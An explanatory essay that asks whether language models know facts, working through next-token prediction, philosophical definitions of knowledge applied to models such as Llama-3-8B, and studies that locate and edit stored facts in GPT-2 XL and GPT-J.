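# Whether a language model knows things, or only writes them down

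## Where a language model's knowledge could be

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people regularly ask them factual questions. When an answer is right, as many are, people tend to say that the model knew it, and researchers often talk the same way. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to know something, and a language model fits their accounts awkwardly. It holds an enormous amount of information in a form that nobody can simply read, computes with that information briefly, and produces text. Someone who says "the model knows" could be referring to the stored information, the computation, or the text.

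### How a model answers a question

In the strict sense, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that this function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot app.

When a user asks a chatbot "What is the capital of Australia?", the chatbot's software puts a standing instruction in front of the question and sends both to the model. The instruction might be "Answer concisely and correctly", which is the wording *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses in a similar example about France. Together, the instruction and question form the context, which is all the text the model has to work with when it begins its answer.

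The model processes the context with its parameters, also called weights. A large model has billions of these numbers, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a huge body of web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training continues with curated example conversations and answers that people have ranked, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text. The word "Canberra" appeared near "capital" and "Australia" in the training text, and training adjusted the weights to make it a likely continuation, without anyone entering it in a table of capitals.

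The network turns each token of the context into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions, so the numbers at the end of the text come to reflect "capital" and "Australia" together. Other layers work on each position separately. These temporary numbers are called activations.

A language model's activations can carry facts that it doesn't write down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the researchers found a group of activations that stood for Texas, a word that appears in neither the input nor the output. To check that the answer depended on this group, they suppressed it and switched on the activations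 for California instead, and the model produced "Sacramento". They say that the model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas, and that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example is well documented, but it is unclear how typical it is.

At the last layer the network computes one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose the answer has got as far as "The capital of Australia is", and suppose (these figures are invented, and treat each city as a single token) that the scores are 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne", with everything else negligible. A function called softmax turns the scores *u* into probabilities *p*:

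$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Canberra gets 87 percent, Sydney 12, and Melbourne a little under 2. Sydney is a real temptation for real models, too. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prints the written reasoning of a small model faced with the question of which city the Sydney Opera House is in. Running through Australia's big cities, the model writes that Sydney "is the capital", which is true of New South Wales and false of the country. (It then places the Opera House in Petersham.)

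The software then has to pick a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one, so the same context yields the same text every time. More often, the software samples a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin explain a common refinement called temperature, a constant that divides every score before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the invented scores become 10, 6 and 2, and Canberra's probability rises to 98 percent. Sydney's is still nearly 2 percent, so a user who asks often enough will eventually get Sydney.

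If the draw is "Canberra", the software appends it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. A full stop is now likely, followed by a special token that ends the answer. Each pass takes the model's earlier words as input along with the user's. If the draw had been "Sydney", the next pass would have continued a text that already contained "Sydney".

### What lasts

A language model's parameters are the same after it answers a question as they were before. Jurafsky and Martin state that prompting updates no weights and changes only the context and the activations. The text also remains for as long as the conversation lasts.

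Activations are a less obvious case, because the software keeps some of them after each token. Attention needs two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for every past token, and, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, systems store these in a cache to avoid computing them again. The cache holds nothing that the text and the parameters don't already determine, so it isn't a separate memory. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states formally that, for a fixed model that runs deterministically, the keys and values at any position are a function of the tokens up to that position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They removed the cache, recomputed everything from scratch, and under greedy decoding got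 the same 30 tokens as before. The models were small and the outputs short, but the result follows from the standard design of these networks, so size shouldn't change it.

The sampler picks between Canberra and Sydney at random, so the question and the weights don't determine which one it picks, and the only record of the choice is the token itself. But anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute the activations.

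The writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, likens the weights to DNA, an inheritance, and the context to a scratchpad of notes that someone wakes up to in a hotel room and doesn't remember writing. The comparison shows how much depends on the text. But it leaves out that running the same weights over the same notes produces the same activations again, whereas the hotel guest can't recreate their earlier thoughts by reading the notes.

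### What it takes to know something

Propositional knowledge means knowing *that* something is so, for instance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Knowing a person is different, and knowing how to ride a bicycle may be too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the three conditions from which discussions of propositional knowledge usually start. A person knows that *p* if *p* is true, the person believes that *p*, and the person is justified in believing it. The truth condition means that nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. The belief condition connects the fact to the person. The justification condition is meant to rule out guesses. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but didn't know it would land tails.

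In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that these three conditions aren't enough for knowledge. Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem* (2011) quotes from one of his two cases. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without knowing it. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but it is true by luck, and hardly anyone wants to call it knowledge.

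Many philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition for knowledge that rules out luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, no proposal has won general agreement, and rival definitions of knowledge also differ over what belief and justification are. Those differences matter when asking whether a machine knows something.

Containing information is much weaker than any of this. An atlas contains the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nobody thinks the atlas knows it. Shanahan (2022) makes the same point about models in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But saying that Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech, and Shanahan thinks the same is true of a bare model, because predicting "Burundi" as the likely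 next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. This argument covers only the bare model. Shanahan thinks it is at least coherent to attribute beliefs to a whole system built around a model, though a simple question-answering chatbot doesn't qualify, and later objected to readers who had taken the 2022 paper as reductionist.

Unlike an atlas, a model uses the information it contains. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers count an internal state as representing a thing only if the state carries information about the thing and the system uses that information to produce its behaviour. The Texas activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to meet both conditions, since replacing them changed the answer. Millière and Buckner also warn that the fact that a model learned by predicting tokens doesn't show that this is all it does. None of this shows that a model knows things, but it does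 mean that the encyclopedia comparison can't settle the question alone.

### Three views

There are three main candidates for what a model knows, and each of them takes for granted that only truths can be known.

The storage view holds that a model knows whatever its parameters encode, even if it never writes it. On this view, the model knew about Canberra before anyone asked, and still knows it when it isn't running. A good deal of research makes this view attractive, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gathers much of it. Allen-Zhu and Li, working with synthetic facts, estimated that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or a little under 2 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Other groups have traced individual facts to particular neurons and edited them there.

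On the access view, a model knows a fact if it can dependably produce or use it when suitably asked. "Dependably" excludes one-off successes. "Use" includes facts that a model can rely on without writing them down, like the one about Dallas and Texas. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "suitably". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard, requiring the model to be right more than half the time on each of four differently worded questions about a fact, two in each direction (who played there, where did they play). In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact which emerges on one task during training often fails to emerge on others, and that different tasks draw on distinct sets of parameters for the same fact. If that holds widely, what the parameters encode is harder to separate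 from how one asks than the image of a database suggests.

On the output view, a model knows only what it has written or what is in its context. Before "Canberra" appears, the model has a strong tendency to write it but doesn't yet know it. The case for this view rests on answers that don't exist until the model writes them. The output view differs from a blunter one that *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) calls deflationary, on which a model knows whatever it asserts, simply by generating it. The output view limits what a model can know, but it doesn't count every sentence the model writes as knowledge.

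### Three cases that divide them

Views about where a model's knowledge is disagree on harder cases, but they all agree that a good model knows an easy fact once it has stated it. For example, the model's parameters encode that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model gives that answer almost every time, and the answer is in the text it has just written.

A model can encode a fact but never produce it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can fail to answer Oasis, yet correctly fill in the club's name when given the original passage about Oasis, cut off just before that name. They count a fact as encoded if the model passes a test like the second one, and they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning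 they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent.

Suppose that nobody supplies the helpful passage, and the model never writes about Oasis and the Boardwalk. On the storage view, it still knows the fact. On the output view, it doesn't, because it has written no such text. On the access view, the answer depends on whether a hundred words of the original article count as a suitable way of asking. By Calderon and colleagues' standard they don't, so the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it.

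Arithmetic divides the views differently, because a model can do some calculations unaided but needs written steps for others. *Large Language Models* (2026) records a model's attempts at a few products. With no help, the model answered 26,911 for 299 × 89, when the right answer is 26,611, and it also got 378 × 64 wrong. With the steps of multiplication and a worked example in its context, it got both right, along with another product it had already solved unaided. Stronger models can do more without writing out steps, but they also have limits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, but that frontier models can't do five-digit ones unless they can write out steps. This is partly because a single pass runs through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs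 more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, where the next pass can use them.

Whether a language model knows that 299 × 89 is 26,611 depends on where its knowledge is taken to be. On the storage view, it probably doesn't know this, because its parameters encode a way of multiplying and most likely not this particular product. The same holds even after the model has written the right number, because writing doesn't change the parameters. A defender of the storage view could stretch "encode" to cover whatever the stored method would yield, but would then have to say that the model knows a vast number of products it will never compute. On the access view, the answer depends on whether being suitably asked includes having room to write out the steps. On the output view, the model comes to know the product when it writes the digits.

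A model can also write a true sentence by chance. After "The capital of Australia is", a badly trained model might give Sydney 45 percent, Canberra 35 and Melbourne 20. If the sampler happens to draw Canberra, the model writes the same sentence a good model would have, though nothing unusual happened inside it. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain the workings of models to non-experts, includes a quiz that covers this point. According to its correct answers, a model produces both true and false statements by predicting likely text, and if it adds that it is 99 percent sure, that figure is also predicted text.

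On the access view, the model doesn't know the capital, because if it is asked ten more times it will answer Canberra only three or four times. On the storage view, it depends on whether a 35 percent chance of answering Canberra is enough to count as encoding the fact. On the output view, the sentence could count as knowledge because it is written and true, and on the deflationary reading it does. Anyone who wants to exclude it, as most philosophers would exclude William's coin, has to appeal to how the sentence was produced, which a reader can't see from the text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes two answers about Australia's capital from a model with half a billion parameters. The original version wrote that the capital is Canberra and stopped. A version with further training wrote the same sentence, then falsely added that Canberra is the largest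 city in Australia, is on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. The false additions read as smoothly as the true sentence before them.

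## What different definitions of knowledge say about a model

Whether a model knows the true things it writes depends partly on what knowledge is. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from philosophy and rewrote each as a condition that a language model could meet. Using greedy decoding, they tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, met several of these conditions for one fact, that platypuses are mammals.

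Most of these conditions mention belief. For Fierro and colleagues, a model believes a proposition if its confidence in that proposition is high compared with the alternatives (Canberra rather than Sydney as Australia's capital, for example). The raw probability of a sentence is a poor measure of belief, because models give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. This is a thin notion of belief, and under richer theories a model might not have any beliefs.

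### Coherent true belief

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is just true belief, provided that "belief" means something demanding. A lucky guess doesn't count because a guess isn't a belief, and nobody can hold a belief without holding related ones. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a strict requirement of coherence. With *B(p)* for "the model believes *p*" and *K(p)* for "the model knows *p*", it is:

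$$K(p) \iff p \,\wedge\, B(p) \,\wedge\, \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)] \,\wedge\, \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

In words, *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies *p* is false.

Llama answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, as mammals do. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Those last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by this definition Llama doesn't know that they are.

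I think most people would find that verdict harsh. People say things like "mammals don't lay eggs" and "birds fly" with exceptions in mind, and on that reading the statement about mammals contradicts nothing. Llama could also state the exception when the researchers asked it to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It wrote that monotremes, the group platypuses belong to, are mammals that lay eggs. People would also fail the condition as written, since it requires anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them.

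Researchers usually use a much looser standard. Fierro and colleagues describe a common test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", even though the same model might answer Hamburg when the wording changes.

### Justified true belief

The traditional definition asks for a reason instead of complete coherence:

$$K(p) \iff p \,\wedge\, B(p) \,\wedge\, J(p)$$

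For Fierro and colleagues, *J(p)* holds if the model or its inference is "partially interpretable", meaning that it can provide a rationale for *p*, possibly with ad hoc methods. Researchers might trace the belief to training documents that plainly state *p*, or get the model to write out its reasoning. Llama's step-by-step answer listed the features of mammals, identified which ones platypuses have, addressed the fact that they lay eggs, and reached the right conclusion. The steps were correct, so on this definition Llama knows that platypuses are mammals.

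The problem with this definition is that it only requires that researchers can extract a reason from the model, whereas the traditional account requires the knower to have a reason for the belief. A rationale that Llama writes on request may not be what produced its earlier "yes".

Fierro and colleagues mistakenly attribute this definition to Robert Nozick, whose famous account of knowledge leaves out justification. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a person knows *p* if *p* is true, they believe it, they wouldn't believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Fierro and colleagues also write in a footnote that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, 18 years before that book came out. The error matters for the platypus case because, under Nozick's actual conditions, whether Llama knows something depends on how it would have answered if the facts had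 been different, not on whether it gives a fluent rationale.

### Knowledge as a basic state

Timothy Williamson rejects attempts to build knowledge out of belief and other parts. In *Knowledge and belief*, Williamson (2015) compares this to asking what to add to red to get crimson, where the only answer that works is "being crimson", which explains nothing. He prefers to explain belief through knowledge. On his account, someone who merely believes that a glass contains water acts as if they knew it. Wright (2017), in *The Variability of Knows*, calls this position epistemic primitivism because it treats knowing as a basic state of its own kind.

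The version for language models in Fierro and colleagues is much cruder:

$$K(p) \iff p \in \text{the model's knowledge bank}$$

The bank could be a distinct part of the network, although in 2024 the researchers knew of nobody who had identified one. The deflationary reading treats the bank as whatever the model outputs. Llama then knows that platypuses are mammals and that mammals don't lay eggs, because it wrote both. A model that answers Canberra in one conversation and Sydney in the next knows that each is the capital of Australia, even though the paper's sketch of a logic for this definition requires knowledge to be consistent.

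On the deflationary reading, asserting something is enough for knowing it, so mistakes, guesses and lies all count as knowledge. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, defends a rule that one should assert only what one knows. Such a rule makes sense only if speakers can break it, and on the deflationary reading a model can't, because it would know whatever it asserted. Fierro and colleagues see the problem and recommend using other definitions.

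But the reading has little to do with Williamson. The paper rightly says that he treats knowledge as basic, though it wrongly describes him as a relativist for whom truth is relative to the agent. Its condition for knowledge doesn't require *p* to be true, whereas Williamson (2000) writes in *A State of Mind* that "one knows *p* only if *p* is true". In the chapter the paper cites, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, he is scathing about relativists who can't explain what "true for her" means beyond "she believes it". Brown (2005), in *Williamson on Luminosity and Contextualism*, classes his treatment of knowledge claims as invariantist, meaning that the standard for knowing doesn't shift with the speaker's context.

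On the real view, a model could lose knowledge without any change in its parameters. Williamson gives the example of a well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard that Lincoln has been shot. The citizen used to know that Lincoln was president and now doesn't, although nothing in the citizen's head has changed. Similarly, when a country changes its president, a model trained before the change would stop knowing who the president is. Williamson allows that "perhaps robots with AI can know truths", but the view gives no criteria for testing Llama's answers. It makes the platypus question depend on whether Llama has mental states.

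### Virtue and prediction

Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth and reaching it because of that aim. The adapted condition is:

$$K(p) \iff p \,\wedge\, B(p) \,\wedge\, V(p)$$

where *V(p)* means that whatever causes the model to believe *p* is motivated only by truthfulness. Fierro and colleagues suggest ways to test this without giving a verdict on the platypus. Researchers could trace the answer to training data and check, from the model's activations, whether it distinguishes reliable data from unreliable. Or they could look for a difference between the mechanisms of recall and guessing. One group had already taken a step in that direction, by discarding facts that a model still got right after losing a critical part of the question.

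The word "only" makes this condition very hard to meet. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers partly for reasons other than truth. A student who learns the capitals to pass an exam would also fail the condition. Fierro and colleagues also admit that virtue and justification may turn out to be equivalent once researchers settle on concrete tests.

Under the last definition, a model knows *p* if believing *p* leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. Formally, the model *probably* meets the coherence definition for *p*, and probably meets it for each relevant *q* that it believes because it believes *p*. An appendix suggests 0.95 as a possible threshold for "probably". Researchers who edit facts inside models already use a similar test. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a different football team, they check whether the model also changes the league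 he plays in and the country where he lives.

Llama passes this test on platypuses, according to Fierro and colleagues, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of most mammals. That result depends on what is relevant. The exception hardly matters for sorting photographs of farm animals, but it is all that matters for a question about egg-laying mammals.

The predictive definition is credited to J. L. Austin, but the attribution looks strained. In a well-known passage from "Other Minds" (1946), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Austin argues that normal cases stand unless there is some special reason to suspect that something is wrong, and that the bare possibility of error isn't such a reason. Relevance matters there too, but it concerns which doubts a knower has to deal with, whereas the adapted definition is about which further predictions a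 knower has to get right.

These definitions give different answers about whether Llama knows the same fact, even though what it wrote is not in dispute. Llama knows the fact under the justification and prediction definitions, but not under the coherence definition. Under the deflationary reading, it knows the fact only in a trivial sense. The virtue definition and Williamson's own view leave the question open.

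### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and 36 percent computer scientists. Respondents rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 count as agreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
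|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Some of these numbers reflect the wording of the statements more than the definitions themselves. The statement for coherent true belief left out the coherence requirement, so philosophers may have been rejecting plain true belief. The statement for predictive success used the word "useful", which the researchers suspect misled people. The 84 percent who rejected knowledge as a basic state were rejecting the paper's version of it, which Williamson would presumably reject too.

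Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 percent of philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes, a difference of about one person because the sample included only roughly 38 of them. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 33 percent of philosophers said no and 24 percent said yes, while 21 percent of computer scientists said no and 55 percent said yes. Fierro and colleagues conclude that most scholars think non-humans can know things and that language models have the potential to know "in some sense", but the philosophers' answers don't support the part about language models. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and they were judging the models of 2024.

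### Instrumental knowledge

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) defines a new kind of knowledge around what models do, instead of fitting models to an old definition. Ilker Yildirim is a psychologist and L. A. Paul is a philosopher, both at Yale.

One account calls ordinary human knowledge "worldly knowledge." It draws on a world model, a mental representation that preserves the causal structure of things. For example, a person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a model of how objects move.

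Their next premise is that text is full of tasks, such as writing the summary that follows "TL;DR", and that a network may need to infer the current task and adjust its predictions to predict the next word well. They argue that this ability goes beyond grammar and word patterns, and that it can't all come from post-training, since models without post-training can learn new tasks from a few examples in the context.

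A model has *instrumental knowledge* if its answers are often approximately true and relevant over a suitably wide range of prompts. How much worldly knowledge the model also has is a separate question, and a matter of degree.

This definition doesn't mention belief or justification. The nearest thing to a belief is the network's representation of the task, which shapes its answers somewhat as a belief shapes what a person says. The nearest thing to a justification is the record of success. Whether a model knows something therefore depends mostly on how reliably it succeeds, yet Yildirim and Paul don't say how often it must succeed. When they asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box, it was right all ten times, but when they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. If both wordings belong to the suitable range, GPT-4 didn't know the fact. One could say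 instead that it knew the fact under only the first wording, but that would be an odd way to know a fact about physical objects.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), object that this changes the meaning of "instrumental knowledge". In research on learning, the term already refers to what humans and other animals gain by noticing how their own actions affect outcomes. They argue that predicting the next token is nothing like this. They also argue that models are tools, and so don't know things any more than a map knows the way home or an abacus is good at arithmetic.

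The complaint about the term is fair, and Yildirim and Paul concede part of the larger objection. They say instrumental knowledge has to include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, and that a translation program might have almost none. So their definition alone doesn't establish that models know things in the sense most people care about.

The answer then depends on whether predicting text can produce content about the world. Goddu and colleagues say that no amount of prediction could. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next colour without any idea that there is a traffic light outside. The best evidence against them in Yildirim and Paul is an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network was given only lists of moves from random games,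 but it came to represent the board behind them. The researchers could read the whole state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

Othello has 64 squares, though, and the network had more than a million training examples. The evidence Yildirim and Paul had in 2023 for models trained on ordinary language was much weaker. One study compared models' representations of colours with how people perceive them and found a correlation of about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul say that the step to world models in general takes "a leap of faith".

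The argument from tools seems weaker to me. A guide dog also does a job that people trained it for, and it knows the way home. The obvious reply, that a dog is an agent with its own goals and a language model isn't, makes the argument depend on a claim about agency that Goddu and colleagues assert more than they argue for.

### Sceptics about justified true belief

Other sceptics keep the traditional definition and deny that models meet it. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, says that a model's true sentences are true only by accident. It argues that models learn which words occur together, but have no link from words to things and none of the means people use to check a claim, so they can have at most "unjustified true belief".

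Nothing in next-word prediction checks facts, but "by accident" is too strong. "Canberra" follows "the capital of Australia is" in so much text because Canberra is the capital and people who knew that wrote it down. The fact therefore has an indirect causal route to the model's parameters, whereas it has no effect on how a coin lands. The essay also credits human feedback with making errors rarer, which is another way for the truth to affect what a model writes. Whether this kind of route is good enough for justification is a fair question.

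Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that crediting a model with justified true belief is a category mistake, because belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states. They propose the term "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge, for the structured text that models produce. Their conclusion follows directly from their definition of belief, so anyone who doubts it will dispute the definition. They set aside other theories of knowledge, but remark in passing that one of them, reliabilism, could allow for machines that know, since it requires only a dependable process. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out instrumental knowledge, as long as its defenders don't call it justified true belief.

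### Which view each definition favours

Instrumental knowledge and predictive success both fit the access view, since both depend on how a model answers a range of suitable questions. Coherent true belief fits it too. No finite text could contain everything that follows from a proposition, which rules out the output view, and Llama failed because of how it answered related questions. The virtue definition also leans towards the access view, but it additionally requires the right answer to come from the right kind of process, so applying it means looking at the computation as well as the answers.

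Defining knowledge as justified true belief can support either the storage view or the output view, depending on what counts as a justification. If the justification is a training document that researchers can trace, the model has it before anyone asks a question, which fits the storage view. If it is written reasoning, the model has no justification until it writes the steps, which fits the output view. Llama's knowledge about platypuses would then begin with its step-by-step answer.

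Finding a knowledge bank inside the network would support the storage view well. Williamson's position is harder to place. He imagines Kerry, who once read a good history of China and has forgotten doing so. In a quiz, the right answers come to her from memory traces of the book, but she takes them for random guesses. Williamson suggests that Kerry may know these things unconsciously. If so, a model could know a fact while rating its own answer a guess. That would support the storage and access views and count against any view that ties knowledge to what the knower can vouch for. But because Kerry did come up with the answers, the example doesn't settle what to say about someone whose memory traces never produce anything.

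## When stored information counts as knowledge

An encyclopedia stores more facts than anyone could remember, but it doesn't know them. So anyone who holds the storage view has to say what a network has that a book lacks. The difference has to lie in how the stored information leads to answers, because giving good answers isn't enough. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. Its answers would be good, but hardly anyone would say that it knew what it was talking about. As Millière and Buckner point out, language models aren't machines of that kind, because they write text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

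### Between a written rule and a lucky fit

The philosopher Martin Davies worked on this problem in 1990, with much simpler neural networks in mind. Budding (2025) applies Davies's account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

Davies starts with two extremes. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it, as expert systems such as Cyc do with their databases of pre-programmed statements. Neural networks contain no such statements. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, which is a very weak condition. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and we can't tell from its correct answers which rule it relies on, if either.

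Tacit knowledge lies in between. Nobody can read the rule off the system, but something inside the system works as the rule describes and guides its behavior. Noam Chomsky explained people's speech by their tacit knowledge of grammar, and W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker was following when many sets of rules fit the same sentences. Davies replies that the causes inside the system can settle which rules it follows, and he gives three constraints that those causes have to meet.

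Budding explains the constraints with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first constraint, *semantic description*, is that the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences stand for things by convention, so language models meet this constraint.

*Causal systematicity* is the main constraint. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" depend on the same fact, so a single mechanism should lead from both to "Paris". Another mechanism should handle the sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorized every sentence separately could give the same answers and still fail to meet this constraint. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by intervening on them, because changing the shared mechanism changes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorized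 pair changes only that pair. Block's machine fails this test because it has a separate entry for each exchange.

The third constraint, *syntactic structure* (which doesn't refer to grammar here), requires inputs about the same thing to share some physical feature, such as a pattern of activation, that sends them all to the same mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third constraint. A symbol in a traditional program is the same wherever it occurs, but a network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activation that differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no feature in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, and causal systematicity fails too.

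Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. In language models, words with similar meanings get similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network starts from. She argues that inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together, because the network can then process them in similar ways.

Davies's worry has an even simpler answer for single words. According to Millière and Buckner, each token starts with a generic embedding, which later layers adjust to the context, so "coffee" has a common feature at the input. Budding's weaker constraint, closeness, is needed for inputs that share a meaning but no words, such as "Paris" and "the French capital". But closeness guarantees less than a common feature does, because a network can treat two neighbouring points differently. So Budding's case depends mostly on what happens when researchers interfere with a model.

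She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. One objection is that knowing the capital of France requires the concepts of France and of a capital, whereas a system could follow a rule without having the concepts needed to state it. Another is that people can use a belief in many kinds of situations, while tacit knowledge typically serves one narrow purpose, such as forming sentences. Researchers can test the second point in language models by checking how many different tasks draw on the same stored fact.

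### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence is an experiment from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it there. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and similar models.

To locate a fact, they ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first time they let it answer "Seattle" and recorded its activations. The second time they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. The third time they added the noise again but put back one of the recorded activations, and measured how far the right answer recovered:

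$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately, mattered much more there than attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a subject and produce memorized properties of it.

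Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a lookup table. A "key" *k* (the activations for a subject) goes in, and a "value" *v* (what the model then uses to answer) comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first averaged the activations for its name over a set of short random texts, which gave the key *k*\*. They then searched for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continued "Space Needle is a". Finally they changed the matrix so that the key produced the new value:

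$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Including *C*, which summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, keeps the changes to other stored pairs small. On a standard test, edited models gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

Budding describes a model that, after such an edit, answers questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Berlin. It writes, for example, that someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. One change to the weights alters the answers to many differently worded questions and leaves most other facts alone, as expected if those answers depend on a shared mechanism. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, because some edits don't carry over to paraphrases and some affect unrelated facts.

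### What an edit shows about where a fact is

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing, which is meant to locate where a model stores a fact, barely helps predict whether an edit to that fact will succeed. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that people usually edit, but edits in the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the standard choice, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

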